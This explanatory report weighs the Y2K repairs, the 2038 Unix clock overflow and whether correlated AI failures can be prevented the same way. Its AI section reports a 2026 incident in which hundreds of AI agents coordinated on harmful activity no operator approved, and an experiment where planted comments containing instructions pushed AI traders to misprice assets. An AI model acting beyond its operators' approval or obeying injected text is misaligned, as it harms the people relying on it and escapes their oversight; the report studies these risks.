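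The returns contained errors, but Anderson thought most of these errors exaggerated the problem. One department asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room, and departments disagreed about whether the same model of PC needed its date reset or had to be replaced.

The survey is strong evidence about small organizations, because Anderson published his conclusions three weeks before the rollover and could not have fitted them to the result. It is weaker evidence that repairs were unnecessary, since the scanners worked because their manufacturers had fixed them, and the university's central accounting system needed a patch after a project to replace it ran late.

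Anderson did not extend his conclusion to large banks. He knew from his years in banking of systems that a firm could not trade without and that might fail in ways nobody could fix quickly. Changing such software could take years. In December 1999 he still thought a well-known company might collapse, and he had heard rumors that at least one British bank was misleading itself about its readiness. His evidence therefore supports repairing large central systems in advance and fixing most of the systems around them only after they fail.

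### Why the unprepared escaped

Defenders of the repairs offer several explanations for why countries that seemed to do little had few problems. One is that these countries did more than people thought. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center that compare spending in 1999 with the number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology a country had.

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
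|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy, the standard example of neglect, spent half as much per line as the United States that year. The full gap was wider, because the figures leave out earlier years, when the United States had spent heavily. But Italy still spent $2.5 billion, so the comparison is between a country that did more repair and one that did less, rather than one that did none.

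Italy also had faults. The Senate committee lists failures in courthouse systems in Naples and Venice, problems in the governments of 20 small towns, and a court computer in Bari that erased its data for 1999. The country kept functioning, but it had more faults than Quiggin's account suggests.

A second explanation is that late starters benefited from earlier work. Thomas credits better tools for repairing old code and pressure on suppliers to correct their products. The Conversation makes the same point about software patches, which went to customers worldwide, including those who had not prepared.

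Quiggin gave two answers. If engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, other countries' work could not have helped much. And if it did help, Australia should have waited too. The first answer exposes an inconsistency in the warnings about embedded systems, but it does not apply to packaged software, where one patch can repair a million copies.

His second answer is right for a single country but not for the whole world, because somebody had to find the faults. Australia could have saved money by letting Americans find them first, but a country that planned to wait had to be sure that the patches would arrive in time. Waiting also could not help with unusual software. According to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, no other British hospital used PathLAN for the same purpose, so Sheffield could not rely on another hospital to discover the error.

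The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pressed local utilities to make repairs too. This could explain why ports, banks and oil terminals kept working, but it explains much less about town halls and family businesses, which multinationals were unlikely to inspect.

Two of the committee's other explanations partly support Quiggin. Many organizations abroad turned back their clocks, and many switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty over the rollover. A utility that did this was using a well-prepared form of fix on failure. If these measures worked, many organizations could have avoided an expensive search of their code, although those that turned back their clocks still had to correct the dates later.

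Finally, many faults went unreported. Senator Robert Bennett said that some organizations abroad had denied faults out of embarrassment, even after his committee had examples, according to Deseret News. Surveys found faults at more than 15% of small businesses in France and about 5% of private firms in Britain. The surveys covered different kinds of firms, so the difference may not be due to Britain's larger repair effort.

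Organizations could hide many small faults, but not a national blackout or a closed banking system. Under-reporting is therefore a good reason to think that faults were common, but not that disasters occurred. The President's Council also found under-reporting before the rollover. In surveys, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had heard of almost none. Quiggin took this as proof that fix on failure worked. It is fair evidence that the approach worked for faults companies noticed, but companies could not report in a survey errors like Sheffield's that nobody had found yet.

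Comparing two water companies within Britain avoids some of the differences between countries. Anderson noted in 1998 that his local water company was spending about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. The Senate committee's list of British faults mentions no water company. The northern company may have bought repairs later or had simpler equipment, but it is hard to believe that it needed only a hundredth of the work.

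### When fix on failure is enough

Whether an organization can safely wait depends on how quickly faults appear compared with how quickly it can repair them. For example, a large organization might have 1,000 date faults and a team that repairs 20 a day.

If all 1,000 faults appear on Monday, 3 January 2000, the team needs 50 working days to repair them. Faults are repaired after about five weeks on average, and the last is repaired on 10 March. If the same faults appear evenly over a year of 250 working days, only four appear each day, and the team repairs them at once with most of its time to spare.

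When some faults arrive together and others follow, the time to clear the backlog is:

Days to clear = faults that arrive together ÷ (repairs per day − new faults per day)

Under Gartner's forecast, 350 of the 1,000 faults would appear during 1999, 100 at the rollover, and 550 over the rest of 2000. Those 550 would arrive at about 2.2 each working day. At 20 repairs a day, the team would clear the January backlog in 100 ÷ (20 − 2.2), or about six working days.

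| How the faults arrive | At the rollover | New faults per day afterwards | Repairs per day | Working days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Evenly over a year | 0 | 4 | 20 | No backlog |
| Gartner's forecast | 100 | 2.2 | 20 | 6 |
| Gartner's forecast, with few engineers available | 100 | 2.2 | 5 | 36 |

If the organization can work on paper for ten days and all 1,000 faults appear together in January, it can leave at most 200 of them until then and has to repair the other 800 in advance. If the faults are spread out, as Gartner forecast, the organization can leave them all until they appear, provided it has its full team. The case for repairing everything beforehand therefore depended heavily on the belief that most faults would appear at once, which Gartner did not expect even though it did much to publicize the threat.

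The last row shows the effect of correlated failure. An organization that relies on outside engineers may not get them if every other customer calls in the same week. At five repairs a day, the backlog lasts seven weeks, and the organization would need to repair 72 of the 100 January faults in advance to clear the rest within ten days.

Anderson had seen fix-on-failure work after a disaster. In the early 1990s a bomb at Bishopsgate in London destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days because their main and backup sites were both inside the police cordon. No firm was reported to have gone out of business, although sellers of backup services had long claimed that an average firm could not survive such a loss. But engineers and new machines were available because the rest of the country was unharmed, and they might not have been if Y2K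 had caused failures everywhere at once.

The model treats all faults alike, but in practice a few matter far more than the rest, and a good team would repair those first. In some places even a short delay does harm. A software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems pointed out, in a comment on Quiggin's retrospective post *Y2K*, that blood samples spoil. If all of a laboratory's blood analyzers failed together, urgent tests would soon back up and samples would become too old to use.

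The model also assumes that someone notices each fault on the day it appears. In Sheffield, noticing the fault took about 100 working days. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 faults stay hidden that long, while the other 990 arrive evenly and last a day each. The 10 hidden faults then cause 1,000 days of wrong results, slightly more than the others combined.

The PathLAN case is a serious problem for Quiggin's rule. PathLAN processed blood tests over the course of a week, so his exception for systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, would not have covered it. Fix on failure is enough when staff will see the fault quickly, can clear the backlog before manual work breaks down and can undo the harm. It is usually enough for a wrong utility bill, because the customer will complain, but not for a wrong risk estimate, because the patient has no way to know the right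 one.

Not all such systems needed a full search of their code. Someone at Sheffield could have entered data for a few women with known results, set the test date to January 2000 and compared the answers, which would probably have revealed the error in an afternoon.

### Whether failures would have cascaded

The most frightening forecasts assumed that failures would spread, with a telephone fault stopping a power company, which would then stop a water company. Thomas gives two reasons why this did not happen. The largest companies, which sat at the center of the major supply chains, had repaired their systems and the connections between them. Systems also depended on each other less than people had feared, and there were often alternatives when one failed.

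The repairs deserve credit under the first reason, while the second means that the danger was smaller from the start. The faults that occurred partly support the second. Medicare's contractors rejected bad dates instead of copying them into their own records. Other intelligence systems compensated for the satellite's failure. Every computer failed at Godiva's chocolate shop in New York, but the shop was operating again within three hours and the trouble apparently didn't spread.

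There are a few possible exceptions. The Senate committee lists cascading failures on transmission lines in Pakistan and a fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that cut its output by 45%, but it could not confirm that Y2K caused either.

These cases show how isolated failures behave, but thousands of failures at once would behave differently. If each failure causes half a new one on average, 10 initial failures lead to 20 in total (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), and 1,000 lead to 2,000. If each causes more than one, the total keeps growing until few systems are left to fail. The average in January 2000 was evidently well below one, but it might have been higher with more failures, because spare capacity and standby staff can cover only so many at once.

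Even without the large repair effort of 1998 and 1999, whole industries probably would not have collapsed, because few embedded systems needed the year and Gartner expected the failures to be widely spread. A long period of wrong payments, late benefits and closed offices seems more plausible. Nobody can measure how bad it would have been, because the organizations at the center of the network made the most repairs.

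### Whether the last dollar was well spent

The Senate committee judged the effort justified because, on the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, the consequences of inaction looked too dire to risk. Bennett said the spending was "very much worth it". It is fair to judge officials by what they knew at the time. But the committee compared the whole effort with doing much less, and a program can be worth its total cost even if much of the money was wasted.

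Suppose a company spends $2 million on repairs. The first $1 million removes a 5% chance of losing $100 million, which reduces the expected loss by $5 million. The second $1 million removes a 0.1% chance of the same loss, which reduces the expected loss by only $100,000. The company gains $3.1 million overall, so the program looks like a success, but it would have gained $4 million if it had stopped after the first $1 million.

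Much of the lowest-priority work resembled that last million. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no date-dependent systems, yet its instructions included checking the microwave ovens. Another commenter on his post remembered filling out a compliance form for a calculator program that never used the date.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin accepts that programmers in large organizations fixed many bugs and that the repair of those organizations' critical systems was a success. Thomas accepts that the threat was exaggerated "to some extent", partly by suppliers and consultants with something to sell.

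They still disagree about systems in the middle, such as a bank's tax calculations, which are important but wouldn't endanger anyone if they failed. A programmer gave Quiggin this example and argued that correcting wrong capital gains figures, and dealing with the lawsuits that followed, would have been slow and expensive. Quiggin replied that such calculations often go wrong for other reasons and that people mostly correct them afterwards. The programmer's argument is stronger where one fault would have corrupted millions of accounts at once, but Quiggin's is stronger where an office would have had to correct only a few dozen.

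Records of what the repair teams found could have shown how many systems were of each kind. Quiggin complained that Australia accounted for a A$12 billion program in a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis. Anderson's survey had already shown a cheap way to do better by asking, for each faulty system, what would have happened if nobody had touched it until January.

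## The 2038 clock overflow

The debate over how much Y2K repair was necessary still matters in practice because another date fault will affect many computers at once on 19 January 2038. Programmers knew about this fault before 2000. *Forward to the Past* (Umbelino, 2026) quotes a September 1999 Y2K compliance page for Boa, a small web server. Boa's developers wrote that the year 2000 was irrelevant to their software and that 2038 was the year to worry about.

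### Counting seconds in 32 bits

Unix, an operating system whose conventions Linux and many others adopted, measures time as the number of seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. Many systems keep this number in 32 bits, or binary digits. One bit marks negative numbers, which stand for dates before 1970, so the other 31 can count up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A short calculation turns this into a date:

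1. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the count covers 24,855 full days, with 11,647 seconds left over.
2. The 68 years from 1970 to 2037 have 24,837 days, including 17 leap days. The remaining 18 days lead to 19 January 2038.
3. The 11,647 seconds make 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds.

At 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038, a signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970 will be, in binary, a 0 followed by 31 ones. One second later it becomes a 1 followed by 31 zeros. In the usual encoding, a leading 1 is worth −2,147,483,648, so the clock jumps back to 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901.

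Some failures come early, as they did before 2000. A program that calculates the end of a thirty-year loan has needed dates beyond the limit since January 2008. The 2000 rollover took a day to cross the time zones, but Unix time is the same everywhere, so countries will have no warning from one another of failures that occur at the limit itself. It will be 10:14 p.m. on 18 January in New York and just after noon on Tuesday 19 January, a working day, in Tokyo.

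### Why a wider number breaks things

A 64-bit count of seconds lasts about 292 billion years, and most modern computers already use one. Widening the count in an older system causes the same problem as lengthening a year from two digits to four, because everything stored after it has to move.

Suppose a program reserves four bytes for a time and keeps an account balance in the next four. It gets the time from a shared library, which is code that many programs use. If someone recompiles only the library to use eight-byte times, the library overwrites the balance. On most processors the second half of the new time is all zeros, so the balance becomes 0 and no error appears. *Should be built with 64-bit time_t on 32-bit GNU architectures*, a request to the developers of a message-passing library, warns that recompiling 32-bit libraries this way is generally unsafe. That library was an exception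 because its interface did not use the operating system's own data types.

Stored files have a similar problem. One version of ext2, an older Linux file system, stores each date in 32 bits. *Themis* (2026), which describes a tool for testing file systems, reports that ext2 replaced any date after the 2038 limit with the limit itself. All files saved after the limit would then appear to have changed in the same second, and a backup program that copies only recent changes might skip them. Installing a new operating system doesn't fix this if the disk keeps the old format. Databases with 32-bit time fields also need conversion, and two systems that exchange 32-bit times over a network have to switch together or translate between the old and new formats.

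A repair that takes less work keeps the 32 bits but stops using the first one for negative numbers. This extends the limit to 7 February 2106 without moving any other data. But the number can no longer represent dates before 1970, and every program that reads it has to follow the new rule. The change is similar to moving the pivot year in a windowing repair, and it has the same risk that two systems will read the same value as different dates.

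APNIC's *The last time* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, lists the limits of several formats.

| Format | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network Time Protocol | Seconds from 1900, no negative numbers | 7 February 2036 |
| 32-bit Unix time | Seconds from 1970, with negative numbers | 19 January 2038 |
| HFS+, an older Apple file system | Seconds from 1904, no negative numbers | February 2040 |
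| FAT32, common on memory cards | Calendar dates from 1980 | End of 2107 |
| ZFS and NFSv4 file systems | 64-bit Unix time | Billions of years away |

### Repairs to Linux

A small number of Linux developers have done much of the repair. Arnd Bergmann, who oversees the Linux kernel's support for different processors, spent several years on it. Corbet (2025), in *The future of 32-bit support in the kernel*, reports Bergmann's summary of the work. Developers finished repairing the kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2020. That year they also updated musl, a C library that programs use to get the time from the kernel, and in 2021 they updated the larger GNU C Library. On 32-bit systems, though, the GNU library gives a program the wider time value only if the program was compiled with the right setting.

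Distributions, which package Linux with thousands of programs, then had to rebuild their software. *Debian*, a forum post by xeno74, quotes the Debian project's count that 6,429 of its 35,960 packages (18%) used the Unix time type in their source code. The affected libraries had to change together. Debian (2025) completed the switch in version 13 for every processor type except i386, the old PC design, which it keeps only to run legacy programs. It warned that owners of software from outside Debian would have to rebuild it and check for "possibly silent data loss".

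Some companies began that work at once. Chen (2025) quotes an August 2025 message in which a Siemens engineer reported that some of the company's internal packages for 32-bit ARM processors no longer built because most libraries had new names. This was a nuisance, but when a package fails to build, its owner can at least see that it needs attention.

Bergmann did not consider the problem solved. He estimated that a program using futex, a kernel function that makes one part of a program wait for another, has about a 50% chance of handling time correctly. Many Python and Rust components that connect to system libraries were also faulty. The kernel still offered the old 32-bit time calls, which let such errors go unnoticed until 2038. In July 2026, Bergmann (2026) was reviewing changes that would let people disable more of those calls, so that programs depending on them fail now, while somebody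 can fix them.

Bergmann expected no 32-bit desktop system to survive 2038, but this matters little because Linux desktops moved to 64 bits about twenty years ago. Embedded systems matter much more because manufacturers still make boards with 32-bit ARM processors, and he thought the kernel would have to support them for at least another ten years. A 32-bit processor can handle 64-bit time, but only with updated software.

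Some owners cannot easily get that software. Agarwal (2025) asked kernel developers for 2038 fixes to version 3.18, which dates from 2014 and runs devices built around an old Qualcomm modem chip. Bergmann replied that the standard kernel had never fully supported the chip, so upgrading would be hard. He suggested that a device might avoid the overflow if it set its clock to 1 January 1970 at every start and never needed the real date.

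### Network time runs out first

Computers set their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), and the seconds count in its main timestamp format will return to zero on 7 February 2036. This should be less serious than the 2038 overflow, because NTP works mostly with differences between clocks. If a server's count has just restarted and stands at 5 while a client six seconds behind is still at 4,294,967,295, ordinary subtraction puts the clocks 136 years apart. Subtraction that keeps only the last 32 bits of the result gives the correct difference of 6 seconds.

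The commenter willy (2017), in *Summary of the DebConf 2038 BoF*, expected bugs in some programs that use the protocol, but no confusion in the protocol itself. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein expected many of those programs to become "rather confused". The two predictions are compatible, and nobody seems to have tested enough programs to know how many will fail.

The 32-bit subtraction works only if the client's clock is within about 68 years of the correct time. A device whose clock starts at 1970 will be just within that range in 2036. After 19 January 2038 it will be outside the range, and could set itself to the early 1900s unless its software corrects for this.

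### Exposed devices and known faults

Pedro Umbelino, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, has tried to count vulnerable systems by looking at what computers reveal over the internet.

| Type of system | Number visible | Likely at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time servers that reveal enough detail | About 200,000 | Almost 60%, on 32-bit systems |
| Apache web servers on Debian | About 900,000 | About 76,000 |
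| Boa web servers | About 500,000 | Most |
| Fuel tank gauges | 5,000–10,000 | Most, with some confirmed |

These figures measure exposure to the fault better than harm. The time servers come from a sample of 1.5 million, and those that reveal their details may be older than the rest. A 32-bit server with current software may be safe, and a 64-bit server may still run an old program that is vulnerable. The Boa count is more convincing because its developers stopped maintaining it in 2005 and it runs mainly on small devices such as cameras and routers. Bitsight sells security monitoring, so it benefits from concern about such devices. However, internet scans cannot find offline equipment, which Umbelino thinks may be the larger part.

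The best documented faults are in fuel tank gauges, which measure fuel and detect leaks in underground tanks at petrol stations, hospitals, airports and military bases. NIST's *CVE-2025-55067 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes how the clock in one model, the Veeder-Root TLS4B, returns to December 1901 when it reaches the limit. The fault disrupts leak detection and may prevent users from logging in or seeing past records. In October 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) told owners to wait for a repair from the manufacturer. A rival, Dover Fueling Solutions, had already issued an update for a similar flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem*.

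Both flaws are listed in the databases because an attacker can trigger them now by changing the clock. Umbelino has also confirmed 2038 faults in cars, printers, smart TVs, alarms and other products. The more alarming possibilities he lists, such as faults in nuclear submarines and power plants, are conjecture so far.

Devices that can't be updated have to be replaced. Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 tank gauges would cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion, or $20,000 to $36,000 each, and would most likely take four to five years because few technicians are qualified. The United States has about 192,000 facilities with regulated underground tanks. If each needed one new gauge, the same workforce would need 15 to 19 years, but the overflow is only eleven years away. This is a worst case, because Dover's update shows that some gauges need only new software, and nobody knows how many of the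 others are faulty.

### Why there has been no mobilization

In December 2026 the limit is just over eleven years away. The same distance before the 2000 rollover falls in late 1988, almost five years before Peter de Jager's *Doomsday 2000*. By that comparison, work on 2038 is well ahead, since Linux developers finished fixing the kernel about 18 years before the limit. But the comparison is too comforting for equipment with a long life. A faulty controller that lasts 20 years will still be in use when the overflow comes if it was bought after January 2018. Risky Business' *The looming epochalypse* makes this point about devices now in mass production, and argues that governments should already have issued guidance or even required 64-bit time.

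Repair by a few central projects probably matters as much. Before 2000, each bank had its own COBOL programs and had to pay to search them. Most companies will get 64-bit time when they replace a computer or install an update, without approving a 2038 budget. joib (2017), another commenter in the discussion of NTP, called the remaining work a lot of effort for little immediate benefit, because people with desktops and servers already had 64-bit systems. The large organizations that led the Y2K effort therefore face the least risk on their main computers. If this explanation is right, the people who are worried should mostly be those whom the central repairs do not reach. This is the case, since most of them make embedded products or study industrial equipment.

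The effect of having no cultural milestone is harder to assess. The overflow will come at 03:14 on an ordinary Tuesday in January, and a 32-bit overflow is harder to picture than 99 turning into 00. Both surely reduce press coverage. But banks and exchanges began their Y2K repairs before most of the public was worried, so the most important work did not depend on a famous date. The date may have mattered more for small organizations that started late.

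Many people also believe that Y2K was a false alarm, but there is little evidence that this belief has limited funding for 2038 fixes. APNIC's post calls Y2K a "non-event" and still advises operators to move to 64-bit time well in advance. The belief could still discourage officials from giving warnings. Umbelino recounts that a senior official in Slovenia lost his job after 2000 because people accused him of exaggerating the danger. A survey of the managers who approve equipment budgets could settle the funding question, but none has been found.

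The Y2K councils and centers closed in 2000, and no similar body has taken on the 2038 overflow. Umbelino and Trey Darley founded the Epochalypse Project to raise awareness and encourage repairs, but it has no authority over manufacturers. The founders want people to treat the overflow as a security vulnerability, because a vulnerability gets a public number and a severity score, while an ordinary bug report can sit in a queue for years. This approach has produced results with the tank gauges, but it will do less for products whose makers have closed or ended support.

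### The forecast of 2000

In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem did not expect 2038 to cause "pervasive problems". It reasoned that Y2K came from a widespread programming habit, whereas other problem dates came from the limits of particular software systems. It also thought that, after so much publicity, technical staff were much less likely to be surprised by another such date.

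The committee's first reason was partly right. The limit was in shared software, so a few projects could repair it for millions of users. But programmers also copied the 32-bit time into file formats, databases and network messages, which made it a convention much like the two-digit year. The committee was thinking of "some UNIX operating systems" and could hardly have foreseen Linux in televisions and cars. Its second reason holds for the developers of Linux and Debian, who started early, but evidently not for every manufacturer of tank gauges.

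Current assessments differ widely. According to APNIC's post, there will be little "unplanned drama" if operators prepare in time. Bergmann expects the remaining 32-bit desktops to fail but has helped repair most of what people use. Umbelino warns of a synchronized event with "catastrophic potential", but his project's front page, *Time Integrity & Epoch Rollover Risk (2036–2038)*, makes a weaker claim, that unrepaired systems "may experience" wrong calculations, crashes or other failures.

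Umbelino's argument from scale is weaker than it looks. He compares about 50 million internet-connected systems in 1999 with more than 30 billion today, a 600-fold increase, but Y2K also affected unconnected systems. A count of 32-bit devices could also mislead people, as the early counts of embedded chips did.

One good reason to expect a higher failure rate this time is that connected devices often depend on the date, which a pump controller in 1999 could ignore. They use it to check the security certificates that identify the systems they communicate with. Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* points out that these checks generally fail when the date is wrong, which would cut a device off from most communication even if the rest of it still worked, and might also prevent it from downloading a fix.

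The committee's forecast therefore looks sound for computers that receive regular updates, but much less certain for equipment that nobody maintains. Engineers could reduce the uncertainty by testing a sample of each common type of device with its clock set past the overflow date.

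## Whether correlated AI failure can be prevented in the same way

Engineers can look for 2038 faults by setting a clock forward, but no single setting would reveal whether AI systems are about to fail together, partly because people use "AI failure" for several different problems. Y2K methods suit some of these problems much better than others.

### Three kinds of widespread AI failure

The simplest correlated AI failure is an outage at a company whose model many other services use. A hospital might buy a transcription tool from one vendor and a scheduling tool from another without knowing that both send their work to the same model. On 13 November 2026, an outage at Anthropic affected its Claude chatbot, its coding tool and the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude. Hochstein (2026), who listed that week's computer failures in *Incidents in the news*, could not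 find a cause. An outage like this is at least obvious, and it ends when the provider restores service.

In a second kind of failure, the models keep running, but many of them give the same wrong answer because they learned from similar data or have a similar design. For example, twenty banks could reject the same creditworthy borrower. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns about institutions that run hundreds of AI assistants on one model. Each assistant may look acceptable alone while their combined errors exceed what the institution can tolerate. These errors are easy to miss because a second model used as a check may repeat them.

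The third kind is a gradual loss of human control, with no discrete failure to count as an incident. A bank might let AI draft its loan decisions, then approve small loans, and then approve all loans. It might then lay off most of its loan officers. Each step may save money and work well, but after ten years the bank may have nobody who can judge the decisions or take the work back.

Shared errors are easier to measure, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026.

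### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. For another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

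Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so buying the two best models from rival firms may give less protection than a customer expects. But the 33% agreement expected from random choice is a low baseline, because a well-written wrong option attracts people too, and unrelated test-takers would also match more often than that.

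*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but the vote often did not select it.

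Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. A system that chooses among these models' answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems.

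Seventeen problems is a small number, and Chen's 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in a problem's official answer would also make every model look wrong on that problem, and even a few such mistakes would change the result noticeably.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But the measure exaggerates how much the models have in common because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

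After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, human forecasts on 179 questions shifted toward both the models' answers and the true outcomes. Spiro found no clear influence from the models after allowing for the shift toward the true outcomes. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the models don't influence people.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

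Two models will agree a lot if both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

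That result is less reassuring than it seems, because question difficulty had to be estimated from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the method classifies the affected questions as hard, which hides the blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem correlated, but the correlation appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison.

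When a hospital uses one model to check another and both are wrong, the check fails whatever the cause, but the fix depends on the cause. If the models share a flaw in their training data, a model trained on different data could catch the error, but if the question is simply hard, the hospital needs a better model or a person who knows the answer.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested how much customers could gain by choosing models that differ. They used a file compressor to measure how similar the answers of 38 models were, because texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They formed groups of five models whose answers differed most. On ten sets of test questions, majority votes by these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from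 equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because current models are alike.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

Adding more models reduces only the part of their error that they do not share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. If each model's behavior has variance σ² (a measure of how much it scatters) and the average correlation between models is ρ, then for N models:

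Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Averaging across more models reduces the variance that is independent to each model, but not the variance they share. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 was shared. Averaging ten models would therefore reduce the variance to 0.011, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to 0.010. If the hundred models were independent, it would fall to 0.0002. The correlation was higher among more capable models, though seven models give only 21 pairs to compare.

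Shared behavior can also be useful. When AI traders replaced random ones in a simulated market, prices followed true value more closely. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets where all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments included instructions to use the lower value, so this was a harsher test than an ordinary false rumor, but it shows how an attacker could mislead many copies of a model with one text.

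Hiring is a more disputed example. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none if each firm had independently picked a quarter of applicants at random. But some of the excluded 20% were presumably poor matches for the job and would have failed under any sensible system. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using a single algorithm everywhere makes this kind of exclusion more likely.

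For evidence from outside the laboratory, Tieman and Markou point to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused.

### Comparing the three cases with Y2K

Several features of the two-digit year made it unusually suitable for a coordinated repair.

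| Feature | Y2K | Lost provider | Shared errors | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | Yes, with some early failures | No | No | No |
| Known fault | Yes | Known effect, varying cause | Only after someone finds it | No single fault |
| Test that reproduces it | Set the clock forward | Cut the connection | Questions with known answers | Only partial, by having staff take over |
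| Owner able to repair it | Usually | The provider | The developer, in part | Each organization, but only for its own work |
| No adversary | Yes | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Clear finish | Mostly | No | No | No |

The AI failure most like Y2K is the loss of a provider, because a customer can reproduce it in an afternoon by blocking access to the model. Errors shared across models are much harder to test for, because nobody has a list of the questions that every model will get wrong, whereas Y2K testers could calculate what a program should print on 1 January 2000. Test results also go out of date sooner, since a provider can change its model without the customer changing anything.

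The first of AI's two advantages over Y2K is that there are far fewer places to repair. The world had an estimated 36 million programs to check before 2000, while Chen's 67 models came from only 21 providers. If a provider corrects an error in its model, it corrects it for every customer, including those who never knew about it. Linux developers gave computer owners a similar benefit when they repaired the 2038 fault in shared software.

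The other advantage is speed, because when a model runs on the provider's computers, customers can receive a correction without installing anything. But a bad update can spread just as fast. Corrections also do not automatically reach models that people have downloaded and run themselves, so old errors can persist in those copies as they did in old COBOL programs.

Having few providers also makes it harder to arrange a backup. Suppose three providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all AI work, and each can take on a fifth more than its usual load. If the largest one fails, the other two can absorb 10% of the total, leaving 40% that neither can handle. A company that tested its switch to a second provider on a quiet day would not discover this shortfall.

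### The software flaws that AI finds

The closest current parallel to the Y2K repairs concerns flaws in ordinary software rather than failures of AI. In 2026, AI systems began finding very large numbers of security flaws in shared software, many of them in code that people wrote years ago.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the surge from April, when Anthropic introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. By 13 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed that year, about 315 a day and more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

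Such counts are a poor measure of danger, as early counts of embedded chips were. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) notes that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, but only 3 warranted entries in the main public catalog.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 40 software vendors and open-source projects access to Mythos before a general release so that they could repair their own products first. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thought this might be the largest effort of its kind ever. It also warned that most makers of critical software were outside the program and had only until other models could find the same flaws to fix them.

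The people who maintain open-source software soon had more reports than they could handle. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, writes that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70. A team that could handle 30 a month would fall behind by another 40 each month. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. These duplicate reports are a small, harmless case of correlated AI behavior, and they suggest that attackers with similar tools would find those flaws too.

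In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to be a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. One obvious use would be to remove duplicate reports. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Poireault reports that at least five industry groups also started projects to speed up repairs.

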